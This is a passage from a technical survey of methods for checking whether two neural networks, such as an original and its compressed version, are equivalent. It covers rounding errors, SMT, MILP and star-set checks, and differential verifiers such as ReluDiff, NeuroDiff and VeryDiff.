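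One solution is to replace the curve with straight pieces. Narodytska and colleagues describe earlier work by Pulina and Tacchella that did this for sigmoid networks but could only handle small ones, with about 20 hidden neurons. The pieces have to enclose the curve from above and below for a proof to be valid. Using more pieces makes the enclosure tighter but gives the solver more cases to check.

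### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A proof over the real numbers doesn't cover the rounded arithmetic of the deployed network. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 preserves the function over the reals. But on a computer that keeps three decimal digits, an outgoing weight of 1 becomes 0.333, so a signal of 1 becomes 3 and then 3 × 0.333 = 0.999. In binary floating point, the same rescaling can change the last bits of the result. Rescaling by 2 normally leaves the result unchanged, because it only affects the exponents of the stored numbers.

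In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to finished proofs. They first proved that small image classifiers were robust using MIPVerify, an exact verifier that works with an optimisation solver. They then darkened a certified image until the verifier could only just certify it, and obtained the altered version that came closest to a wrong label. Finally, they added random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel to that version until rounding errors changed its label.

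One experiment used 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers on ordinary processors and graphics cards. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found an image that the running program misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. Of these 82 cases, 32 used the Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate.

These five programs use the same weights and compute the same function over the reals, but Jia and Rinard found that their outputs already differed after the first layer. A full-precision network may therefore not be strictly equivalent to itself when run on different hardware.

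One way to allow for rounding errors is to prove a tighter bound over the reals, such as ε = 0.049 when the claim is closeness with ε = 0.05. Jia and Rinard object that nobody knows in advance whether this safety margin is large enough, because a network can magnify its own rounding errors. They constructed a network with a neuron that, in exact arithmetic, always falls short of activating by the smallest possible amount. CROWN, a verifier that uses approximations, certified the network as robust. With all five programs, however, rounding errors activated the neuron for some inputs and changed the label. Multiplying the outputs by 10⁷ would make the tiny difference look like an ordinary one. Someone who supplies a "compressed" network could use the same trick to pass an equivalence check.

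A margin does work if it comes from a proven bound on the rounding errors. When a program adds n products of 32-bit numbers in any order, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 784 products whose absolute values add up to 50, this is roughly 0.002. The verifier has to carry this bound through all later layers of both networks, and the bound doesn't cover methods such as Winograd, which calculate the sum differently. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results apply to.

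In their paper on BNNs, Jia and Rinard call correctness guarantees "effectively unobtainable" for exact verification of nontrivial full-precision networks. This seems too pessimistic for closeness, where a small rounding error can be added to ε. It is more convincing for label equivalence, since any rounding error can change the label when two logits are almost tied, and for strict equivalence, which a single changed bit violates. Teuber and colleagues use exact fractions, which protect against rounding errors in the verifier but not in the deployed network, and they mention numerical stability as a subject for further research.

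As another remedy, Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network. If all activations are multiples of one step size and all weights are multiples of another, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. As long as the rounding error is less than half that product, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple removes the error, so the program and the verifier agree exactly. BNNs are the extreme case of this approach, but it also works with more bits.

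### Weights of 2 to 8 bits

Narodytska and colleagues write that their encoding could in principle handle weights with a fixed number of bits, but that scalability is "even more challenging there". Going from one bit to two needn't be a problem, because two bits are enough to store the weights −1, 0 and +1, and weights of 0 make the formula smaller.

Larger weights make the encoding grow, because an input with a weight of 5 counts five times. A sequential counter can add 5 to its count in one step, but it still needs a variable for every total up to the threshold. The table shows the effect for a neuron with 100 binary inputs and a threshold at half the largest possible total.

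| Weights | Average size | Largest total | Variables in the counter | Bits for a binary total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 7 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 400 | 20,000 | 9 |
| 8-bit | 64 | 6,400 | 320,000 | 13 |

With this counter, each additional bit roughly doubles the number of variables. Storing the total as a binary number avoids this growth, as the last column shows, but the solver then has to handle addition with carries. As with the parallel counter for BNNs, the solver may have to try many values before it detects a contradiction.

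Activations with several bits make the encoding even larger. An 8-bit activation consists of eight binary digits, worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. If all 100 inputs are 8-bit and the weights have an average size of 64, the neuron has 800 literals and the largest total is about 1.6 million. A sequential counter would need around 650 million variables for this neuron. Jia and Rinard reduce the number of variables at the input by using fewer grey levels. They write each pixel in unary form, which takes 255 variables for 256 grey levels but 10 for 11 levels.

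The rounding argument still applies, because whole-number inputs and weights give a whole-number sum. But an 8-bit activation has 256 values, so it needs 255 integer thresholds, while a BNN neuron needs one. As with BNNs, an engineer who has changed only biases and scaling factors can compare these thresholds before using a solver.

This doesn't help when comparing an 8-bit network with its full-precision original, as in the mammogram case. The original still has real-valued activations, so the query has to combine its ReLU neurons with the compressed network's rounding steps. In a mixed-integer program, each ReLU neuron adds a variable with two possible values, while rounding an activation to 8 bits adds a variable with up to 256.

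## Exact checks on full-precision networks

Researchers have tried three ways to get a definite answer on whether two ReLU networks are equivalent over the real numbers. An SMT solver can work on the disagreement query directly, a MILP solver can look for the largest disagreement, and path enumeration divides the domain into pieces on which both networks are linear. All three have produced proofs, but only for small networks or pairs of identical copies.

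### Giving the query to an SMT solver

Eleftheriadis and colleagues give every hidden neuron one real variable for its weighted sum and one for its output, linked by the usual two-case condition for ReLU. The two networks share only the input variables, and a final condition says that their outputs differ in the chosen sense. For two classes, "different labels" becomes

(y₁ ≥ y₂ and y′₂ > y′₁) or (y₂ > y₁ and y′₁ ≥ y′₂),

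where the mixture of ≥ and > gives ties to the first class. Their program doesn't support closeness with p = 2, whose squares would take the formula out of linear arithmetic.

The solver Z3, running on a laptop, first compared each network with an exact copy of itself. The largest network had two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and 5.6 million parameters. Z3 proved strict equivalence in 1,435 seconds and label equivalence in 1,581 seconds.

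Identical copies are an easy case, because both networks apply the same formula to the same inputs. A solver that simplifies its input can recognise that two matching neurons in the first layer are the same expression, do the same in each later layer, and reach the contradiction y ≠ y without determining whether any ReLU is active. The running times suggest that Z3 did this. It took about 80 microseconds per variable on the smallest two-layer MNIST network and 64 on the largest, whereas the running time of a search through cases would have grown much faster than the formula. Eleftheriadis and colleagues present these runs as sanity checks of their encoding, which seems right.

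They then compared networks with one hidden layer against separately trained networks with two, with a limit of 10 minutes per query. On MNIST, Z3 refuted strict equivalence for all five pairs in 2 to 45 seconds. Running both networks on a single image would have been faster, since two separately trained networks give different numbers on practically any image. Z3 also found images that violated closeness and label equivalence, usually within two minutes, though one label equivalence check ran out of memory.

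Proofs appear only for the smaller task, where networks with ten inputs learned to recognise bit strings with at least three consecutive 1s. The first column below gives the number of neurons per hidden layer in the one-layer and two-layer networks.

| Neurons | Closeness, p = 1, ε = 5 | Closeness, p = ∞, ε = 10 | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | proved, 35 s | proved, 48 s | refuted, 0.23 s |
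| 20 / 10 | refuted, 0.2 s | proved, 157 s | refuted, 0.4 s |
| 35 / 15 | proved, 385 s | proved, 531 s | proved, 182 s |
| 50 / 20 | refuted, 245 s | timeout | refuted, 86 s |
| 100 / 30 | timeout | out of memory | refuted, 240 s |
| 150 / 40 | timeout | out of memory | refuted, 450 s |
| 200 / 50 | timeout | out of memory | timeout |
| 300 / 60 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Some of these checks were unnecessary. The largest difference between two outputs is never more than the sum of all the differences, so a proof of closeness for p = 1 and ε = 5 already implies closeness for p = ∞ and ε = 10. For the third pair, Z3 took another 531 seconds to check the weaker claim.

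The paper doesn't make clear whether the solver's inputs could only be 0 or 1. It calls them 10-bit vectors, but the only input constraints it describes are lower and upper bounds, which would also allow values such as 0.37. The label proof for the third pair suggests that the inputs were bits. If they had varied continuously between 0 and 1, two separately trained networks would almost certainly have disagreed near a boundary between labels, unless both gave every input the same label. Ten bits allow only 1,024 inputs, so a program could run even the largest pair on all of them in well under a second and answer every query in the table, including those on which Z3 timed out.

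No such shortcut exists for the lane-keeping networks, whose six inputs vary continuously. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared versions trained for 30, 35 and 40 rounds. Z3 refuted strict equivalence in 2 seconds for each pair but timed out on closeness with ε = 0.5. An output of 1.04 stands for a steering angle of 60 degrees, so 0.5 is about 29 degrees. The solver could not determine whether the two versions always steer within 29 degrees of each other.

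### One changed weight, then two

Because refutations came so much faster than proofs, Eleftheriadis and colleagues designed a test in which a proof should be possible. They took an MNIST network with 10 hidden neurons and 7,960 parameters, altered a few parameters at random, and compared the result with the original. The changes apparently ranged in size from 0.000001 to 0.1. Using the same generous values of ε as before, Z3 proved closeness in 30 seconds for both norms when one weight was altered, but timed out when two were.

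A rough calculation by hand does better. Suppose the altered weight belongs to a hidden neuron and has changed by 0.1. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the neuron's output changes by at most 0.1, and the total change across the ten logits is at most 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's outgoing weights. The total could reach 5 only if that sum were at least 50, which is unlikely for a network of this kind. A second altered weight adds another small term of the same form.

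The number of cases doesn't explain the timeout either. Ten neurons plus at most two altered versions have at most 2¹² = 4,096 activation patterns, and each pattern gives a linear program with 784 inputs. A program written for this purpose could probably solve them all in 10 minutes. Z3 is a general solver that calculates with exact fractions, so it is slow on long sums with many-digit weights.

The label check timed out even with one altered weight. The two networks are probably not equivalent, but the alteration shifts the boundaries between labels very slightly. Counterexamples therefore exist only in the narrow gaps between the old and new boundaries, and Z3 would have had to find one in a 784-dimensional input space.

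Specialised tools have since taken up the SMT approach. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second-placed tool, NeuralSAT, learns from contradictions as SMT solvers do. But it replaces the solvers' general arithmetic with approximate bounds designed for neural networks, and uses these bounds to discard impossible cases.

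### Looking for the largest disagreement

Two years before the Z3 experiments, *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) encoded both networks as a mixed-integer program. The program searches for the largest violation of equivalence, whereas a satisfiability query may return a tiny, uninteresting one.

The encoding needs a lower and an upper bound for each neuron's weighted sum s. In the miniature, s = −2x₁ + x₂ + 1 lies between −1 and 2 for the first hidden neuron. With a variable δ that is 0 or 1, the neuron's output h satisfies

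h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ 2δ, h ≤ s + 1 − δ.

If δ = 1, the second and fourth conditions give h = s. If δ = 0, the first and third give h = 0. The second hidden neuron's sum is always at least 1, so h = s always holds and the neuron needs no integer variable.

As with BNNs, these conditions are loose while the solver allows δ to be fractional. For example, when s = 0 the true output is 0, but δ = 1/3 allows any h up to 2/3. Tighter bounds on s reduce this looseness and sometimes determine a neuron's state. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore compute rough bounds with interval arithmetic, then tighten them by solving small mixed-integer programs that cover two layers at a time, each limited to 20 seconds.

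For labels, the violation is how far the second network's highest logit exceeds its logit for the class that the first network chose. When the miniature's second bias rises from 2 to 3.9, the maximum violation is 0.4, at the input (0.5, 0). When it rises only to 2.5, the maximum is 0, which proves label equivalence. To avoid a strict inequality, the program also requires the first network's top class to lead by a small fixed margin. A proof therefore doesn't cover inputs where the lead is smaller than that margin.

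Kleine Büning and colleagues also check a weaker relation, top-k equivalence, which requires the first network's top class to be among the second network's k highest. For k = 1, this relation and the later top-k argsort equivalence of Eleftheriadis and colleagues both reduce to label equivalence. For k = 2, top-k argsort equivalence requires the two networks to have the same first two classes in the same order, while top-k equivalence accepts a compressed network that moves the original's top class to second place. Top-k equivalence isn't symmetric for k above 1, so exchanging the two networks can change the answer.

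### The radius within which two networks agree

Kleine Büning and colleagues expected compressed networks to agree mainly near their training data, so they looked for the largest distance from a given image within which the labels always match. They find it by asking the solver for the smallest radius that contains a counterexample. Maximising the radius subject to equivalence doesn't work because the solver also chooses the input, so it can stay at the centre, where the networks agree, and increase the radius without limit.

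The radius the search returns depends on how large a violation has to be to count. In the miniature with the bias of 3.9, the centre is (0, 0) and distance is measured by adding up the changes in both inputs. The two versions give different labels as soon as x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.42. If the search only counts violations of at least 0.1, it returns a radius of 0.44, although the input (0.43, 0) is a counterexample with a violation of 0.05. The search therefore shows that the networks are not equivalent at 0.44 and beyond, but it doesn't prove that they are equivalent below 0.44. To prove equivalence, the solver has to maximise the violation within a fixed radius slightly smaller than the one found.

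Kleine Büning and colleagues ran their experiments on digit images of 8 by 8 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 16. They compared a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons to pruned versions of it and to smaller networks trained to imitate it. The comparisons covered inputs around the centres of five dense clusters of training images. The original network and an imitator with 36 hidden neurons have 84 ReLUs in total, the size that Teuber and colleagues later gave for this method.

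The radii stayed roughly level until pruning had removed half of the weights, and they were clearly smaller at 80% and 90%. Some grew between 50% and 80%, perhaps because a heavily pruned network concentrates on the digits that are easiest to classify. All the distances were small, however. In one counterexample, the original network correctly classified an image as a zero, as a person would, but the version with 20% of its weights removed classified it as a 6. The image differed from the centre of its cluster by at most 13.6 grey levels in total, less than it takes to turn one pixel from white to black.

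Label checks took 1 to 30 minutes on a two-core laptop. Many searches with k = 2 reached the three-hour limit and returned only a range for the radius. When the input was unrestricted, the solver always found a counterexample within a minute, but Kleine Büning and colleagues consider these counterexamples irrelevant in practice because the images don't resemble digits.

MILP remains in use for small networks. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) calls the exact encoding complete but inefficient, and reports that even strong commercial solvers generally give inaccurate bounds when hundreds of neurons are undecided. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, uses MILP only for smaller networks, after a faster method has narrowed the bounds on each neuron.

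### Following the same inputs through both networks

Path enumeration passes a set of inputs through a network and splits the set whenever a ReLU is active on one part and inactive on the other. The network is linear on each part, so its outputs there are easy to describe. Comparing two networks takes one more step, because the output sets alone don't show which outputs come from the same input. For example, two identical networks that map the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself have equal output sets, but arbitrary points from the two sets could differ by 1.

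Teuber and colleagues keep the points matched by writing every input as

x = c + Gα, with α in P,

where c is a fixed point, G is a matrix, and P is a set of allowed values for α, given by linear constraints. They call this combination a star set. A layer's weights and biases change only c and G. At a ReLU that can be active or inactive, the program adds the condition "sum at least 0" to P in one copy and "sum at most 0" in another, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the second copy. After the last layer, each part has its own c, G and P.

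The program then returns to the original c and G, keeps the narrowed P, and sends that part of the input set through the second network, which may divide it further. Each α then describes the same input in both networks, so the difference between their outputs is a linear function of α, and linear programming finds its maximum.

For x between −1 and 1, the network max(0, x) divides the interval at 0, and the network max(0, x − 0.1) divides the right-hand part again at 0.1.

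| Part | First output | Second output | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.1 | x | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | x | x − 0.1 | 0.1 |

The networks therefore never differ by more than 0.1. For label equivalence, the program divides every final part again by the class that the first network predicts, and checks that no other class can score higher in the second network. With ten classes, this can require solving 90 linear programs for each part.

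### From 15 hours to 26 minutes

Teuber and colleagues tested nine pairs of networks. Four pairs came from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and had five inputs per network. The other five pairs classified 8 by 8 pixel images of digits. The basic version, which divides the set at every undecided neuron, took a total of 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) to prove all nine pairs equivalent on the chosen domains.

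To reduce the number of parts, the program encloses the possible outputs of an undecided ReLU in a parallelogram instead of dividing the set. If the enclosure is tight enough to prove closeness, the search can skip everything below that point. If it isn't, the program divides the set at the first undecided neuron and tries again. Enclosures can also add unnecessary work, because the extra outputs they allow can make a later neuron appear undecided when its state is fixed.

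| Strategy | Total time for nine pairs |
|---|---|
| Divide at every undecided neuron | 54,390 s |
| Enclose first, divide only where necessary | 2,489 s |
| The same with simpler linear programs | 1,631 s |
| Divide as often as on the previous path, minus one | 1,553 s |
| Divide as often as on the hardest path so far | 19,191 s |
| Know the right number of divisions in advance | 635 s |

The last row relied on an earlier run to find the right depth for each path, so it isn't a usable method. It shows that better guesses about where to stop dividing could save at most another 60% or so, unless someone also makes the individual steps faster.

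The best usable version beat the MILP method on all four aircraft pairs. It took between 85 and 327 seconds per pair, while MILP timed out after three hours on three of them. MILP was faster on four of the five digit pairs, in one case taking 3.9 seconds instead of 94.5. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the digit networks' 64 inputs slow down their linear programs. They chose domains that were hard for their basic version, so the results don't show how the two methods compare on typical problems.

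NNV and nnenum, which finished fifth and sixth among the seven ranked tools in the 2025 competition, still use star sets. *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* describes a related idea, which converts each ReLU network into an explicit decision structure with a linear function for each case. Computing with these structures gives the exact set of inputs on which two classifiers differ. The paper's worked example is a very small problem, a continuous version of XOR.

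### Joining two networks into one

Most verifiers expect a single network, so an engineer can combine the two networks into one and check a property of its output. The joined network sends the same input to both halves, which stay separate until the last layer subtracts one half's outputs from the other's. If every output of the joined network always stays between −ε and ε, the original networks' corresponding outputs differ by at most ε. To compare predicted labels instead, the engineer has the joined network return both sets of logits and writes a property that lists the combinations in which the highest logits belong to different labels.

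If one network has fewer layers, the engineer pads it with neurons that pass their input on unchanged. After a ReLU layer no value is negative, so one extra ReLU neuron per value is enough. But the padding and the larger matrices add computing time. Two separate layers, each with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, have 20,000 weights in total, while the joined layer has 40,000 entries, half of them zeros. Teuber and colleagues rejected this approach for path enumeration because it would cancel the benefit of a smaller second network.

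The approximations in standard verifiers also discard information about how similar the halves are. Suppose both halves compute max(0, x) for the same x between −1 and 1. A verifier might enclose the ReLU between an upper line, (x + 1)/2, and a lower line, x/2. These bounds allow the first half's output to lie on the upper line while the second's lies on the lower, so the verifier can only show that the outputs differ by at most ½, although they are identical. Splitting the interval at 0 removes the error, but a network with hundreds of undecided neurons may need a great many splits.

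Until recently, two networks had to be merged into one before a standard query could cover both. Most verifiers read the property to check in the VNN-LIB language and the network from a separate ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging was necessary because version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. They object that the merged file isn't the one that will run on the device, and that merging prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network.

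*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced in December 2025 that a VNN-LIB query can now declare several networks, require their inputs to be equal, and state a condition on their outputs. It can also declare one network equal or isomorphic to another, which might help a solver recognise a compressed copy with the same structure. Each network's declaration specifies its number types, such as 32-bit integers or 64-bit floating-point numbers.

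Roy and colleagues specify that a solver should report an error if the two ONNX files use different versions of the format's set of operations, which changes over time. This could affect comparisons of an old network with a new one, because an owner who exported the original network years ago may have to convert it first and would then again be checking a converted file.

The 2025 competition took place in July, before this release. Kaulen and colleagues define a competition problem as one network, one property and one time limit, so an equivalence check could enter only if its two networks were joined into one. The winning tool could read a joined network, since its underlying library supports general computation graphs. A standard query format doesn't make the query easier to solve, though, and a solver that reads two networks may still join them internally.

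### Why refutation is quick and proof is slow

Disproving equivalence takes only one counterexample, while proving it requires ruling out counterexamples under every activation pattern on the domain. Teuber and colleagues used the same program for both tasks, on domains of the same size. Proofs took 173 seconds on average. On 900 other domains where the networks were not equivalent, the program found a counterexample in 890, taking 2.7 seconds on average. The MILP method found counterexamples in at most 315 of them within two minutes each, because it had to assign values to the integer variables of both networks before it had a valid input.

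Teuber and colleagues constructed these 900 problems by sampling random inputs until the networks disagreed, then using each such input as the centre of a domain. Running both networks on the centre would therefore have solved all 900. The comparison shows which solver finds counterexamples faster, but not that either finds any that sampling would miss.

Simple tests should therefore come first. NNV first runs a network on a fixed number of samples, then tries rough approximations, and uses exact analysis only if these fail. An exact solver is most useful for refutation when counterexamples are too rare for sampling to find, but it also slows down in those cases. In the 10-bit task, Z3 took 0.2 seconds to refute label equivalence for the smallest pair and 450 seconds for the largest pair it solved.

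The competition's rules also rely on counterexamples being easy to check. When two tools contradicted each other, the organisers ran the network on the claimed counterexample and accepted it only if it violated the property. No comparably quick test is known for proofs in general. This fits the theory, because closeness is coNP-complete and Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved that label equivalence is too.

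These results are hard to compare with those of Kovásznai and colleagues on altered BNNs. Their solvers settled 19 of 20 label checks with two flipped weights, while Z3 failed on a full-precision network with two altered weights and far fewer neurons. But most of the BNN answers were probably refutations, whereas the closeness checks that timed out probably had no counterexample and so required a proof. The solvers, the size and positions of the changes, and the number of trials also differed.

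The two experiments therefore can't show that equivalence is easier to prove for BNNs. In them, a SAT-based check handled 500 hidden neurons per network when disagreements were common enough, while Z3 failed with 10 when disagreements were very rare or absent. A fair test would use the same architecture and number of changes for both kinds of network, and would include altered copies that are equivalent by construction.

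## Bounding the difference between two networks' outputs

Z3 timed out on a closeness check between two networks that differed in only two weights, although a rough hand calculation could probably have answered the question. Differential verification automates that kind of calculation. It pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and bounds the difference between their values, layer by layer, from the first layer to the outputs.

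Suppose two single-neuron networks compute ReLU(2x − 1) and ReLU(2.01x − 1) for x between 0 and 1. The first output lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 1.01. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the second output minus the first is between −1 and 1.01, because it allows the two outputs to come from different values of x. Differential verification instead bounds the difference between the ReLU inputs, which is 0.01x and so lies between 0 and 0.01. The ReLU can't enlarge this difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.01.

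### The two steps

The argument relies on the fact that the change in a ReLU's output always lies between 0 and the change in its input. Let the input be n in the first network and n + d in the second, with d ≥ 0. ReLU is nondecreasing, so the output change is at least 0. Also, max(0, n) + d is at least as large as both n + d and 0, so it is at least max(0, n + d). Subtracting max(0, n) shows that the output change is at most d. If d is negative, swapping the two networks shows that the output change lies between d and 0.

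Weighted sums need a second step. Suppose that a neuron passes on the value h with weight w in the first network, and h′ with weight w′ in the second. Then

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h.

The first term is the difference carried forward from earlier layers, and the second is the new difference caused by the changed weight. A neuron's total difference is the sum of these terms over all its inputs, plus the change in its bias.

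For two identical networks, both terms are zero in every layer, so the method immediately proves that the outputs are equal. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested this case in *ReluDiff*. Their tool, also called ReluDiff, completed the proof in less than a second. They also joined the two copies into one network and ran two single-network verifiers on it. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly could not have found the proof however long it ran.

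### Intervals and splitting

ReluDiff stores the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons as an interval. In one example, the weights of a network with two inputs and two small hidden layers are rounded to whole numbers. Input x₁ ranges from 4 to 6, and x₂ from 1 to 5. Rounding changes the first neuron's sum from 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂, an increase of 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Both versions of the neuron are active for some inputs and inactive for others, so the change in the neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.1. After the remaining layers, ReluDiff bounds the difference between the networks' outputs to between −0.53 and 6.81. With ReluVal, bounding the two networks separately gives −25.76 to 22.93, and joining them first gives −21.36 to 19.13.

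ReluDiff also computes a range for every neuron's own value, because the weight change w′ − w is multiplied by h. These ranges show which neurons are always active or always inactive. If both neurons of a pair are always active, their difference passes through the ReLU unchanged, and if both are always inactive, it becomes zero. Where possible, ReluDiff stores a formula in the inputs instead of a numeric range. For x between −1 and 1, subtracting the range of 2x from that of 2.1x gives −4.1 to 4.1, while subtracting the formulas gives 0.1x, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.1.

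If the final bound is larger than ε, ReluDiff runs both networks on a fixed number of sample inputs. If none is a counterexample, it cuts the range of one input in half and repeats the analysis on each part, where fewer neurons can switch. To choose the input, it multiplies the width of each range by the largest slope that the difference between the networks can have in that direction, and takes the input with the largest product. In an example with two inputs, the first has width 1.5 and a slope of 1.1 in one network, but the slope of the difference is only 0.1, so the product is 0.15. The second has width 1 and the slope of the difference can reach 1, so the product is 1. ReluDiff therefore splits the second input, while ReluVal, which uses the slope of a single network, would split the first.

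Paulsen and colleagues compared 49 networks with copies whose weights they had truncated from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 problems, and neither competitor proved more than 413. The table gives the number of proofs for a selection.

| Networks | Inputs allowed to vary | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
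| Aircraft (ACAS Xu), 6 layers of 50 | all 5 | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 100 | every pixel by 3 grey levels | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 512 | every pixel by 3 grey levels | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | every pixel by 3 grey levels | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 3 pixels, freely | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Activity recognition, 1 layer of 500 | all 561 by 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

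ReluDiff needed 29 seconds in total for the second row and 78 seconds for the third. In the fourth, it averaged just under a minute on each of the 22 problems it solved. Much of the speedup comes from splitting the domain fewer times. For one property of the aircraft networks, ReluVal checked over 66 million parts of the domain and ReluDiff about 66,000.

ReluDiff checks only the output for the target label. On MNIST, it proves that this one score changes by less than 1, where scores usually lie between −10 and 10. This is weaker than logit-closeness, which covers every logit. It also doesn't guarantee that the two networks predict the same label, even when the original network scores one class well above the rest, because another class's score might rise enough to overtake it.

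### Sloping bounds

ReluDiff loses information when it replaces a formula by two numbers, which it often has to do when a neuron can switch. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, showed how to keep a formula in these cases. Suppose that the input change d can be anything from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Then the output change lies between

(d − u) × (−l)/(u − l) and (d − l) × u/(u − l).

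The upper line rises from 0 at d = l to u at d = u, so it is never below 0 or d. The lower line rises from l to 0 over the same range, so it is never above 0 or d. Since the output change lies between 0 and d, it also lies between the two lines.

For example, suppose both inputs range from −2 to 2 and rounding changes a neuron's sum from 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂. Then d = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. ReluDiff keeps only these two numbers. NeuroDiff keeps the formula 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂, plus or minus 0.2, which halves the gap between the bounds.

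NeuroDiff's other improvement is to give some of these output changes their own variables, so that their effects can cancel later. If an unknown change between −0.4 and 0.4 reaches the output by two routes, with factors of 1 and −0.9, adding the intervals gives ±0.76. With a variable, the two terms add up to 0.1 times the change, or ±0.04. The table shows the effect of each improvement on the example network.

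| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| With sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| With sloping bounds and new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Extra variables make the matrices larger, and in NeuroDiff each new one removes the references to older ones. The tool therefore limits their number and prioritizes neurons in the earliest layers, where errors have the most subsequent layers in which to grow.

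On the aircraft networks, whose outputs range from −0.5 to 0.5, Paulsen and Wang tightened ε from 0.05 to 0.01. NeuroDiff then proved 138 problems, compared with 91 for an improved version of ReluDiff. Paulsen and Wang report a gain of 53, but the rows of their table add up to 47. On the largest MNIST network, with 27 pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff proved 83 of 100 problems within 30 minutes each, while the improved ReluDiff proved none.

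They also measured the average bound on that MNIST network after a single pass, before any splitting.

| Change allowed per pixel | Improved ReluDiff | NeuroDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 grey levels | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 5 grey levels | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| 8 grey levels | 3.80 | 1.30 |

Between the first and last rows, the allowed change grows by a factor of 2.7, but NeuroDiff's bound grows by a factor of 6.5. This suggests that much of the bound in the last row is approximation error. Each of the two improvements also reduces the bound more when combined with the other. At 8 grey levels, sloping bounds alone reduce it from 3.80 to 2.39 and new variables alone reduce it only to 3.77, but together they reduce it to 1.30.

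### Differential zonotopes

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, gave every approximation error a variable that lasts until the output. They represent the possible values of a layer as a zonotope, which is the set of all points

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₙgₙ, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₙ are the generators. In the plane, a zonotope with two generators is a parallelogram, and one with three is a hexagon. The range of each coordinate extends above and below its value at the centre by the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the generators.

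The affine step is exact. Multiplying by the weights W and adding the biases b moves the centre to Wc + b and turns each generator g into Wg. If a neuron's sum s can be both negative and positive, with a range from l to u, the ReLU step replaces its output by

λs − ½λl(1 + a), where λ = u/(u − l),

and a is a new variable between −1 and 1. At a = −1 this is the line λs, which never exceeds ReLU(s), and at a = 1 it is the line λ(s − l), which is never below it.

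In the opening example, x = 0.5 + 0.5e, so the first sum, 2x − 1, is e. With l = −1 and u = 1, its ReLU becomes 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25a. For the second network, the same rule gives about 0.254 + 0.505e + 0.251b, with a new variable b. Subtracting the two gives a difference between about −0.50 and 0.51. This range is half as wide as the one from plain intervals, but still much wider than the true range, because a and b can vary independently even though the two neurons' approximation errors are almost the same for any given x.

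Teuber and colleagues therefore compute a zonotope for the difference alongside one for each network, with variables shared among all three. In the affine step, the difference zonotope follows the rule for weighted sums given above. The ReLU step has nine cases, since each neuron of a pair can be always active, always inactive or undecided. If at least one neuron is always inactive, the difference is the other neuron's output, possibly with a minus sign. If both are always active, the difference doesn't change. Each of the three remaining cases adds a new variable.

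For NeuroDiff's example neuron, x₁ = 2e₁ and x₂ = 2e₂, so the difference is 0.2e₁ − 0.2e₂ before the ReLU and 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂ + 0.2a after it, where a is a new variable. This gives the same bounds as NeuroDiff, but the terms in a can cancel in all later layers. In the opening example, the third zonotope limits the difference to 0.01 in either direction.

Their tool, VeryDiff, proves closeness if the final bounds are small enough and otherwise splits the inputs as ReluDiff does. They compared it with the MILP method (MILPEquiv), path enumeration (NNEquiv) and two single-network verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which were run on the two networks joined into one. The second network of each pair was a pruned version of the first, sometimes with further training. The MNIST networks ranged from two layers of 100 neurons to three layers of 1,024. The table shows how many closeness proofs each tool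 found, with a limit of two minutes per proof.

| Networks | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 150 | 121 | 110 | 37 | 16 |
| MNIST | 352 | 175 | 10 | 0 | not reported |

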